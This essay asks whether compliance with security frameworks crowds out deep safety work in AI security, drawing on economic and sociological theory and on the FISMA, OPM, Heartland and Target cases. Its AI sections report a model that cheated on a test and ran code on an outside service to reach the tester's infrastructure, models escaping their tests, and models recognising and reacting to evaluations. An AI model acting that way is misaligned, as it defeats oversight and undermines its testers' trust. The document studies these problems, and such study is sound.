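# AI security as a profession: does compliance with frameworks crowd out depth in safety?

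## What AI security is, and how compliance could help or harm it

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from attack, theft and misuse, and of protecting other systems from AI. People in the field guard the files that make up a trained model, check whether outsiders can trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and build closed environments where developers test models that can write attack code. The work is becoming an occupation and now has its own exams, standards and job requirements. Most of these come from organizations that had already produced similar ones for cybersecurity.

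Cybersecurity practitioners still argue about how well compliance with frameworks has worked in their field. Many point to companies that met every requirement and suffered a breach anyway. In AI, the same argument extends to alignment-relevant risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions, for example by deceiving testers or pursuing a task recklessly. Nobody has a settled checklist for that risk, so it matters whether exams, standards and audits make people better at dealing with such failures or mainly better at passing audits.

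### Security, safety and alignment

Researchers and officials often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish them by intent. They call a system safe if it avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

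They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it on arrival, and a mismatch reveals the damage. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for the altered text. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems need different tools because Eve, unlike noise, adapts to the defence.

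Alignment is a narrower idea than safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits its operators have given it. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem because no attacker is involved. A capable model that looks for ways around a restriction doesn't fit neatly into that category, because it adapts as an attacker does even though no human intends harm. For this reason, the definition above goes further than Lin and colleagues' and includes protecting other systems from what AI systems do.

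AI security and AI safety are closely connected, because a security failure can undo years of safety work. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model itself. They can run it without the developer's monitoring and filters, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

An AI agent with a login poses much the same insider risk as an employee who might misuse one, which security teams have always had to plan for. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI holds that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. This is how a security engineer would handle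 an alignment problem, by assuming the worst about the insider and designing the system to withstand it.

The most troublesome overlap for auditors is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation awareness" and discusses the figures Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, readings of its internal state linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed what the model did, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results. Cybersecurity audits assume that a system works the same way during an inspection as on any other day, which is true of a firewall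 but no longer safe to assume of a model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that present oversight methods largely work on present systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. It lists models' recognition of tests among the pressures already visible.

### Who claims the work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that abstract knowledge separates professions from other occupations. Licences and codes of ethics do not, since beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes of ethics, as Abbott remarks in a passage reproduced in *The professions as an object of study* (2008). An occupation with abstract knowledge can redefine its own problems, keep rivals out and "seize new problems", as medicine did with alcoholism and with hyperactivity in children. On this view,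 professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning accepted control over a kind of work.

By that test, an exam and a certificate do not make AI security a profession. Practitioners would also need a body of theory from which to reason about failures that none of them had seen before. In Abbott's history of librarianship, as retold in a review of the book also titled *The system of professions*, cataloguing was an esoteric skill until librarians codified it and the work passed down to clerical staff. That may be fine for cataloguing, but it would be worse for AI security, whose hardest problems are still open, if people came to treat the codified part as the whole field.

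Cybersecurity bodies have an obvious claim to the new work. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a long-established security training organisation, thinks AI security is roughly where computer security was in 1997. Lee estimates that computer security took 15 to 20 years to develop a workforce structure and that AI security will not have that long. Lee also discusses whether AI security is a new field or an extension of the old one, and writes, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else". The same post advertises a SANS conference on AI security.

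Auditors, by contrast, claim the work because their method can be applied in many fields. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), is the best-known theorist of auditing's expansion into new fields. His *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) notes that professional service firms took the abstract building blocks of auditing out of their original setting and turned them into new advisory services. A firm that can check a hospital's records against a list of criteria can, without knowing much about neural networks, offer to do the same with an AI company's access logs.

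AI researchers are the third group in the contest, and they base their claim on their knowledge of the models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute hopes these will inform formal standards later, but says it does not wish to impose them. Researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, already do something close to auditing. For example, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess Anthropic's own account of the danger from its models.

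The camps also cooperate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI as dedicated to both safety and security research, and Britain's national cybersecurity agency helped AISI rebuild its test environment. Abbott allowed for settlements like this, such as those between lawyers and accountants. The reviewer of Abbott's book thinks the theory can show where contests will break out but cannot predict who will win them. The winner matters here because it writes the exam. Exam bodies usually decide what to cover through a job task analysis, a survey of what practitioners do now. If most of those surveyed are network security staff, the exam will mostly test network security.

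### The vocabulary, on one example

A company that sells access to a large model might log every access to the weights. This logging is a *control*, a specific safeguard. The company may have found it in a *framework*, a published set of practices or controls that an organisation can compare itself against. The best-known framework in cybersecurity comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Knake's *A Checklist Manifesto For Cybersecurity* quotes NIST's insistence that the framework is "not a checklist to perform".

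*Compliance* means meeting the stated requirements of a law, standard or contract and being able to show it. Here, a customer's contract requires the logs, and the company can produce last March's on request. In an *audit*, someone who did not produce the evidence examines it against stated criteria. An outside firm might check a sample of fifty log entries against the list of authorised staff. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that someone or something meets a standard. An organisation's certificate might state that it manages its AI systems as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires, while a person's might state that the company's security manager has passed an exam. Sales material tends to blur the two, but a company can be full of certified people and hold no certificate itself. The customer hopes all this will provide *assurance*, which is justified confidence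 that a claim about the company or its system is true.

*Audit fluency* is skill at producing the evidence and language that auditors accept, whether or not risk falls. A security manager with audit fluency knows exactly which screenshot will satisfy the outside firm. *Safety depth* is the ability to find and fix dangerous failures that are not yet on any checklist. An engineer with safety depth might notice in the logs that a maintenance agent has been opening weight files that none of its tasks called for, and keep investigating until the reason is clear. One person can have both skills, and audit fluency is nothing to be ashamed of.

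*Crowding out* means that compliance work reduces the quantity or quality of safety work below what it would otherwise have been. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe the same company without the compliance work.

### How compliance could crowd out depth

Economists have a precise account of how attention drifts toward whatever someone measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a quarrel over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between one task that the employer can measure and another that the employer cannot. The best rate of reward for the measured task is

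$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the extra pay for each unit of measured performance. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. $C$ is the worker's cost of effort. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast the marginal cost of each task rises as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how fast it rises as the worker does more of the other task. The worker's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement.

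The denominator reflects the familiar part of the theory, that employers should reward less strongly when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The numerator accounts for the second task. If the tasks compete for effort, $C_{12}$ is positive, and each extra unit of measured work displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of unmeasured work, each worth $B_2$, so the employer has to subtract that loss from the gain. If $B_1$ is 3, $B_2$ is 5 and the ratio is 0.8, the numerator is 3 − 4 = −1, and the employer would do best to discourage the measured task even though it has value. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a result about a builder renovating a house, where the owner can measure the builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. If effort moves freely between the two and the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus, even for a builder who does not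 mind risk.

In AI security, passing the audit can be treated as the measured task and open-ended investigation as the unmeasured one. The fit is imperfect because a certificate is pass or fail. Once a team has passed, another hour on the audit brings it no benefit, so the harm is limited to the time and effort needed to pass, though it starts again with the next customer's framework. The model also assumes that workers do some of the unmeasured task unprompted, because they like it or think it right. That seems true of many safety researchers, but the assumption may be fragile. Power cites behavioural studies in which excessive control weakened people's good motives. If that happened here, the loss would be larger than the formula implies.

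$C_{12}$ can also be negative, which happens when work on one task makes the other easier. The subtraction in the numerator then becomes an addition, and the employer should reward the measured task more. Much of the dispute over compliance depends on the sign of this term, which theory cannot determine. If the term is positive, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company could hire compliance staff and give its investigators no compliance work. That works as long as the compliance staff can answer the auditor's questions without asking the investigators.

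Sociologists describe a different danger, in which daily work hardly changes. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, so organisations let daily work differ from the formal practice, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. An AI company decouples when it adopts a written incident procedure with named roles but its engineers keep handling incidents in a chat channel.

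This is hard to reconcile with the economists' account. If practice is decoupled, audits do not shift daily work toward what they measure, and investigators may be free to do their jobs. Meyer and Rowan observe that committed staff often make things work informally, and they decline to judge whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. The harm arises instead because an organisation that depends on appearances has reason to avoid close inspection, which might reveal something embarrassing. Meyer and Rowan find that accrediting agencies and boards tend to go along with this and take credentials at face value. Deep safety work consists largely of looking for embarrassing problems, and a manager who has just shown customers a certificate has little to gain from an investigation into whether the model deceived its testers.

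Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) applied the argument to auditing itself, and held that what people demand of audits does not match well with what audits can do. According to an LSE summary, organisations were adopting quantitative measures to make themselves auditable. Power's 2019 article adds a mechanism that may reconcile the sociologists with the economists. Staff who know that an account of their performance is crude still have to produce the records behind it month after month. In doing so, they come to treat the account as fact and let it guide their work, even though it began as a façade.

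Power has been careful not to overstate this argument. Looking back at *The audit society*, Power (2000) concludes that many of the book's claims need more empirical support. When the thesis first appeared, Power wrote in The Independent that audits, often very demanding ones, are necessary, and objected to a narrow kind of audit pushing out other forms of accountability. The 2019 article also accepts that record-keeping can make a value visible and workable inside an organisation that would otherwise only profess it.

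Hiring is the slowest of these mechanisms and the most speculative. A certificate is easier to see on a CV than depth in safety, so an employer with two hundred applicants and time for ten interviews will be tempted to sort by certificate. This does little harm if people with depth also tend to hold certificates, since they lose little beyond the exam fee. But if many of them come from machine learning research and never sat the exam, the employer screens them out before asking a technical question. The effect could reinforce itself, because the people hired this year write next year's job advertisement and answer the next job task analysis.

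### What compliance leaves behind

To find out what a model did, an investigator needs an inventory of the models the company runs and where the copies are, logs of what each agent accessed or changed, and a budget that covers the investigator's salary. These are dull to maintain, and research teams in a hurry skimp on them, but auditors ask for them every year.

Compliance could help AI security by requiring companies to keep complete records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it searched stored transcripts to find the cases in which its models had left their tests. The first search missed a batch that contained a further incident, and staff noticed the gap only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Sharing records with an evaluator is not compliance with a law or a standard, but it also requires a company to have its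 records complete and in order for an outsider, and here it led directly to a deep finding. In its work on oversight, AISI warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. Compliance would be especially useful if it required developers to track those properties.

Robert Knake, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and wants organisations to turn the NIST framework into a checklist, which NIST says it is not. Security people object that their adversaries adapt. Knake replies that fighter pilots also face adaptive adversaries, as do surgeons if cancer counts as one, and both rely on checklists. He cites a World Health Organization study in which a checklist before surgery cut deaths and complications by more than a third.

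The surgical figure comes from a field that already knew which omissions hurt patients. By Knake's account, good checklists develop when something goes wrong and operators work out why, then revise the list. A checklist can therefore only be as good as the investigations behind it. Some of AI security can already be put into checklists. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that, after an incident of its own, the institute tightened internet access during tests and began to monitor them as they run. Other laboratories could copy both measures now. Checklists cannot yet solve the problem of deceptive or reckless models, because nobody has found a solution for them to record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended.

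### A team with forty hours

Suppose a security team has 40 hours a week and takes 4 hours to investigate each suspicious event, so it completes 10 investigations a week. Then a customer demands an annual audit. To satisfy it, the team keeps proper logs and an up-to-date inventory. Investigators no longer have to hunt for records, so the time for each investigation falls from 4 hours to 2.

If the audit work takes 16 hours a week, the team has 24 hours left and completes 12 investigations, two more than before. If the audit work takes 24 hours, the team has 16 left and completes 8. The break-even point is 20 hours of audit work, which leaves 20 hours for the original 10 investigations. In general, a team with $H$ hours a week whose time per investigation falls from $c$ to $c'$ completes more investigations than before if the audit work takes less than $H(1 - c'/c)$ hours.

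The time an audit saves matters as much as the time it takes. If better records cut an investigation only from 4 hours to 3, the break-even would be 10 hours, and the 16-hour audit that seemed worthwhile would leave the team with 8 investigations instead of 10. If the audit required policy documents that no investigator opens, every hour spent on it would be wasted. Knowing that audits take up half the week, or that they improve logs, is therefore not enough to tell whether they help.

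The sum leaves out quality. A routine password alert and a deceptive model each count as one investigation, though the second might take a month and matter more than everything else the team did that year. A team can raise its count by picking easy cases, which is the same problem as the teachers'.

### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow, from cybersecurity and from AI, differ in almost every detail. Four questions make them comparable.

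1. What did the scheme measure? Exam scores, documents on file, working controls and actual break-ins are very different things, and a scheme can improve on one while the others stay where they were.

2. Did harm fall? A lower rate of breaches among certified companies is weak evidence by itself, since careful companies may be the ones that seek certificates. The comparison that counts is with what would have happened to the same companies without the scheme.

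3. What deep work did compliance displace or make possible? Hours and budgets are the best evidence, as in the forty-hour example. Failing those, it helps to know whether anyone used the audit's records to find something the audit had not asked about.

4. Who chose the assessor, and who paid? An assessor who depends on the assessed company for the next contract has a reason to be gentle. Money is only one form of control, too. Anthropic held the right to veto publication of METR's review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change, and a reader knows this only because they disclosed the terms.

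## The US federal security law: paperwork, then continuous monitoring

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), passed in 2002 and revised in 2014, requires US federal agencies to run a security programme. Each agency must protect its information in proportion to the harm a breach could do, and test its safeguards at least once a year. It must report the results every year to Congress and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. The agency's inspector general, a watchdog independent of its management, evaluates the programme separately.

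### From category to signature

In *State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes how an agency handles a single computer system. The agency first rates the system low, moderate or high impact, based on how much a failure could damage the agency's mission. It takes a baseline set of controls from a NIST catalogue and adapts them to the system. Staff write a security plan, test the controls and put their findings in an assessment report. A senior official then signs an authorisation accepting the risk of running the system.

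In the law's first decade, agencies repeated the exercise every three years. They called it certification and accreditation, although each agency was vouching for its own system.

Each year a House committee under Tom Davis, the law's principal author, graded 24 agencies on a 100-point scale, using reports from agencies and inspectors. The House Government Reform Committee's *Sixth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2006) gives the full scoring method for 2005.

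| Area | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Annual testing | 20 | Share of systems and contractor operations reviewed that year |
| Certification and accreditation | 20 | Share of systems with an authorisation, tested controls and a tested contingency plan |
| Configuration management | 20 | An agency-wide policy on secure settings, less deductions for particular software |
| Plan of action | 15 | How fully the agency tracked its known weaknesses |
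| Incident response | 15 | Following set procedures for reporting incidents |
| Training | 10 | Mostly the share of staff trained |

None of the 100 points depended on whether anyone had broken in. An agency earned points for testing its controls, whatever the tests found. Inspectors could partly correct for this. If they rated the authorisation process "poor", the agency got half the points for its authorised systems, and if they rated it "failing", it got none.

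The inspector's check mattered to the scores. In 2003 three departments had no independent evaluation, so the committee used the departments' own numbers. Veterans Affairs scored 50 in 2002, 76.5 in 2003, and 50 again in 2004. The other two, Defense and Treasury, did not drop back in the same way.

Some of the other score changes are hard to believe as measures of security. The State Department fell from 69.5 to 37.5 in a single year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's staff records, rose from 39 in 2001 to 98 in 2005, an A+. In its *Eighth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2008), the House Oversight Committee expressed confidence in the grades of only four agencies. At the other 20, including OPM, which by then had an A-, auditors had found weaknesses that made it harder to judge security by FISMA criteria alone.

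### What the officials who ran it thought

A former security chief at Veterans Affairs and later the Department of Energy writes in the foreword to O'Reilly's *FISMA Compliance Handbook* that the law "diverted precious resources away from implementing real security programs" in favor of paperwork checklists. By 2009 this was close to the official view. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *More Security, Less Waste* (2010) records an October 2009 hearing at which Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, promised to move agencies from "a culture of compliance to a culture of outcomes". Davis himself said that anybody could check a box, and Senator Tom Carper said certification and accreditation cost $1.3 billion a year.

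GAO's Gregory Wilshusen told the senators that this had happened because OMB's annual questions were about whether a control existed, so agencies mostly measured that and seldom measured how well the control worked. Kundra said the process did make the owners of a system think about its risks before switching it on, but he complained that many agencies then treated the matter as closed for three years.

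John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, brought one system's documents to the hearing, about 2,000 pages in ring binders. Over six years, the department had spent $133 million on 95,000 pages of such documents for 150 major systems, or about $1,400 a page and nearly $900,000 a system. Streufert called their contents "extraordinarily accurate" but said they were out of date within days.

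He criticized the assessment even though he had worked at an agency that did well on it. In April 2005 he had been acting chief information officer at the Agency for International Development, whose latest score was 99.

The paperwork also took up staff time. State's first round occupied a team of 155 from May 2003 to September 2004, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2005), and about 80 staff continued the work afterwards. Many of the 155 were on loan from Diplomatic Security, the bureau that watches State's networks for intruders and responds to them. This suggests crowding out but doesn't prove it, because Diplomatic Security also protects diplomats and investigates passport fraud, and the borrowed staff may not have come from its network teams.

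### Scoring every computer

The State Department built a program called iPost before Congress changed the law. iPost collected the results of automated scans and gave each computer points for every weakness found, so a high score was bad. GAO's review lists ten components of the score. A missing critical patch added 10 points and a missing low-risk patch added 3. A standard application added 5 if it was missing or the version was unapproved. A user's password added one point for each day it was older than 60 days.

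iPost added up a site's points and divided them by its number of computers, which made a small consulate comparable with a large bureau. It then converted the average into a monthly grade from A+ to F. State was supposed to send a warning letter to any site that stayed at C- or below for three months, and 62 of 483 sites received one in the year to March 2010.

In the year to July 2009, measured risk fell by 90% at the State Department's overseas sites and 89% at its domestic ones. Streufert (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Federal Information Security* that scores then levelled off, and that the department decided to make the same grades three times harder to earn.

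Carper overstated both the savings and the evidence when he concluded that State could prove it had better security at a fraction of the former cost. State ran the scans in addition to compiling the binders, and Streufert told the same hearing that he would need eight months to produce those 2,000 pages for a third time unless the rules changed. The claim of better security depends on what the score measured, which Wilshusen said GAO had not yet tested.

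When GAO did test it, the results were mixed. iPost covered only Windows computers, leaving out firewalls, databases and about 5,000 routers and switches. State took each vulnerability's severity score from a national database and used a formula to widen the range of scores, but did not adjust them for the threats an embassy network faces. Scans also missed many machines. GAO examined 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 and found that only 7% reached every Windows computer at the site, while 28% reached fewer than 40% of them.

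GAO warned that a lower score did not necessarily mean lower risk, because State curved some scores and moved responsibility for some weaknesses from one office to another. A computer that went unscanned for 15 days added 5 points to its site's score, plus one for each further week, while a single severe vulnerability could add 10. A site's score could therefore improve when a badly neglected computer dropped out of the vulnerability scans, once State discarded the old scan results, provided the computer's other software kept reporting.

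State replied, in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011), that securing every area was "impossible and impracticable" and that it had meant to set priorities. This is a reasonable defence of the program, but it does not make the 90% figure a good measure of the department's overall risk.

There is better evidence that iPost changed what people did. Of 40 State officials who answered GAO's survey, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week. Twenty had changed how they rolled out patches, and 16 of those said iPost had influenced the change. One official used the letter grade to decide how to spend his time. If it was below an A, he fixed vulnerabilities, and otherwise he could turn to other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict similar behavior.

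Whether fewer attackers got in is a separate question. Streufert's 2010 statement reports that security tickets had more than doubled since 2008 and that malicious code attacks had risen by 47%. Those figures count attacks and reports, so they could rise even as defences improved. His most useful evidence came from testers whom State had invited to break in. In 80% of their successful attacks, they used vulnerabilities already in the national database, so removing those from the network should have closed the easiest routes. The other 20% depended on finding weaknesses that were not in the database. State had a threat analysis team for that kind of work, which iPost could not replace.

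### The case for the law

Jackson's *How about a little love for FISMA?* reports a defence of the law by Matthew Scholl, a manager at NIST. Scholl credited it with measures people had come to take for granted, such as a chief information security officer in each agency, regular testing, risk assessment and the ability to respond to incidents. He said the congressional scorecards were "not FISMA at all". He added that threats had grown while agencies rushed their services online, and that he did not know where the government would be without the law.

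Scholl was right that the law did not create the grades, but the committee based them on reports the law required and on OMB's own performance measures, according to House Oversight Committee Republicans' *FISMA Grades*. Even without the grades, an agency that wanted to satisfy OMB would have collected much the same numbers.

State's experience partly supports Scholl. The law required an annual inventory of systems, and Streufert built his scores from data that State was already collecting, partly for its authorisation reports. He told the senators that the worst mistake would be to do less than before, and that State should keep the paper methods until it had something stronger. But the law was only partly responsible for the data, since Streufert traced about 80% of it to the ordinary management of State's servers and PCs.

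Ron Ross, a fellow at NIST, went further in a 2018 C4ISRNET article, saying that "compliance does work" because NIST's guidance tells agencies to study their attackers and their own weak points. In his view, an agency that merely ticks boxes is not complying. That is a fair reading of the guidance, but it makes the claim nearly impossible to test, because after any breach someone can say that the agency had not truly complied. The same article quotes Tom Etheridge of the security firm CrowdStrike on commercial customers who passed a NIST audit and then hired his firm to attack them. The attackers got in within a day. CrowdStrike sells such attacks, so Etheridge had an incentive to tell the story, but it shows the gap between what Ross means by compliance and what an auditor will accept.

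### The breach at the personnel office

In June 2015 OPM announced that intruders had taken personnel data on 4.2 million people. A month later it said they had also taken the records of about 21.5 million people who had undergone background checks. The intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

Esser (2015), OPM's assistant inspector general for audits, told Congress that his office had found incomplete and poor-quality authorisations in 2010. The problem eased, and auditors dropped the concern in 2012. It returned in the 2014 fiscal year, when 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation missed the deadline and kept running unauthorised. The inspector general's audit for that year is dated 12 November 2014, seven months before the public heard of the breach.

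That audit came too late to keep the attackers out, since OPM had already learned of one intrusion in March 2014, according to SecurityWeek. But the House investigation it describes traced the inspector general's warnings back to at least 2005, the year OPM scored its A+.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican staff, blamed the agency's leaders. A passage quoted in Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model* faults them for failing to keep authorisations current and to use strong multi-factor authentication, "despite years of warnings from the inspector general". This is the best evidence for NIST's side of the argument. The inspectors' paperwork was right, but requiring an audit does not ensure that anyone reads it, and the people with the power to act on the warnings did not.

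The critics can also cite this case. An authorisation is a document, so OPM could have signed all 11 missing ones while still letting people log in with only a password. The inspectors wrote that a system without a valid authorisation was not necessarily insecure, but was much more likely to contain weaknesses that nobody had found.

OPM's later conduct supports this. For the 2015 fiscal year, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorisation, and found that OPM lacked a comprehensive inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. The agency then held an "authorisation sprint" to catch up. GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017) quotes the inspectors as saying that the assessors had too little accurate information to judge the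 risks, and that weak testing of OPM's networks had probably missed vulnerabilities. Even after one of the worst breaches in the government's history, OPM was still authorising systems before it understood them.

### Federal ratings today

Inspectors general now rate each agency's programme "effective" or "not effective". GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022) found that seven of 23 civilian agencies had programmes rated effective in the 2020 fiscal year, and that the share had stayed between 22% and 30% since 2017. Yet officials at all 23 agencies and the Defense Department told GAO that the law had improved their programmes, and those at 14 of the 24 said it had done so to a great extent. Both findings can be true if the programmes started from a low base, but the officials were also judging their own work.

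GAO doubted the ratings themselves because inspectors applied unclear guidance in different ways and a two-point scale hid large differences between agencies. GAO recommended clearer guidance and a finer scale. OMB rejected both, partly because it wanted inspectors to be free to adapt their reviews.

The inspectors' council, CIGIE, has since tried to change what inspectors look for. Its *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Metrics Evaluator's Guide* (2025) covers 20 core metrics and five supplemental ones, each with five levels of maturity from "ad hoc" to "optimized". OMB regards level four as effective. In the guide, CIGIE urges inspectors to weigh the practical effect of a weak control more heavily than its presence or absence, and to accept live demonstrations and the results of break-in tests as evidence. This addresses much of what Streufert and Kundra complained about in 2009.

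Inspections still rely partly on paperwork. One of the new metrics measures how well an agency maintains its "cybersecurity profiles", which set out its current and target security, and much of the suggested evidence consists of policies, plans and strategies. Inspectors may also rate a programme below level four as effective if the agency's mission and resources justify it. This lets a sensible inspector overlook a missing document that makes no difference to security, but two agencies with identical maturity levels can also receive opposite ratings.

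## The payment card standard: companies that passed and were breached

Under FISMA, OPM could leave 11 systems running without authorisation. Card companies have more power to enforce their rules. A shop that does not meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) faces monthly fines and can lose the ability to take card payments. Even so, thieves took tens of millions of card numbers from companies that assessors had passed weeks or months earlier.

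### Questionnaires, scans and audits

Visa led the work on the first version of the payment card standard in 2004. In 2006, Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which has maintained the standard since. It has 12 main requirements, covering areas such as firewalls, access to data and testing. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, count 79 detailed items under these requirements. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, count 851 separate controls in almost the same text.

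The card brands enforce the standard through contracts. Banks must comply to remain members of the card networks, and each bank demands proof of compliance from the merchants whose card payments it handles. Every merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own security and has an approved company scan its systems each quarter. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit by a qualified security assessor, who works for a firm on the council's list. Merchants with fewer than a million, which includes most shops, need no audit.

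A small shop's assessment therefore depends heavily on honest answers. Rahaman and colleagues found that an outside scanner could check only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire. They found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely, although a card brand may fine the merchant if a breach follows.

A scanner is a program that sends thousands of requests to a merchant's server and checks the replies for signs of known weaknesses. Each weakness has a severity score from 0 to 10, and the merchant must fix any that score 4 or more before it can pass. The merchant chooses and pays the scanning company. In *Security Experts*, Vaas (2007) reported complaints that some merchants wanted the cheapest and easiest certificate they could get.

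An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that fines for non-compliance run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the merchant fixes the problem. If non-compliance leads to a breach, the merchant may also have to pay for its customers' credit monitoring or lose the right to process cards.

### Heartland, 2008

Heartland Payment Systems relayed card payments from more than 250,000 merchants to the card networks. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, records what the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, told a workshop at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia about the company's breach.

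Heartland had a web form, several years old, that was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the site runs them. Intruders used it in late 2007 to enter the corporate network, where they hid for almost six months while looking for a way into the separate network that processed payments. Heartland said in a statement, quoted in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), that it was last certified in April 2008 and that the intruders entered the payment system in May. They then installed software that copied card details passing through the network.

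Heartland announced the breach on 20 January 2009, and Visa took the company off its list of compliant processors in March. *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List of PCI DSS Validated Service Providers* (Dissent, 2009) reported that Visa was to restore it on 4 May, after a fresh assessment. Electronic Payments International reported that Heartland kept processing Visa payments in the meantime, under tighter conditions. The scheme's heaviest penalty, barring a company from processing payments, is evidently hard to use on one that so many shops depend on.

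Court papers put the number of stolen cards at more than 130 million. That figure covers both Heartland and Hannaford, a supermarket chain, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*.

The standard may not have covered the SQL injection flaw in Heartland's web form. The council's rules for scanners, in the version Rahaman and colleagues used, require merchants to fix such flaws. But the version of the standard that Stevens and colleagues read covers only the part of a network that holds card data, and Heartland's form connected to the corporate part. If the same boundary applied in 2008, an assessor could have followed the rules without looking at the form. Carr concluded that auditors need a wide enough scope to catch an attack that starts on one network and crosses to another.

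Carr also complained that assessors had passed Heartland repeatedly without finding the flaw, although criminals had used the same method many times in the preceding months. He thought competition and client confidentiality kept assessment firms from sharing what they knew. But even the forensic investigators Heartland hired afterwards, who knew there had been a break-in, needed six weeks to find the cause.

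### Target, 2013

Mulligan (2014), then finance chief of the US retail chain Target, describes its breach in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*. Target was certified under the payment card standard in September 2013 after meeting about 300 requirements. On 12 November, intruders entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malicious software on the tills, which copied the details of about 40 million cards from 27 November until the middle of December. They also took names, addresses or other contact details for up to 70 million people. The Justice Department alerted Target to the theft on 12 December, and Target told the public a week later. Target's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2015), puts the cost over two financial years at $162 million after insurance.

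The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) compares the attack with the standard, relying on press reports and outside experts. The standard already covered some of the apparent failures. For example, the intruders may have used a default account in management software, and the standard requires companies to remove or change default accounts. It also requires them to monitor critical files for unauthorised changes. Target could have met that requirement by allowing only approved programs to run on its tills, which it hurried to do after the breach.

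The contractor's login is a less clear case. The standard requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, from anyone who connects remotely to a payment network. But the contractor had probably been logging in to a billing system that was not technically part of that network. The intruders somehow got from the billing system to the payment network.

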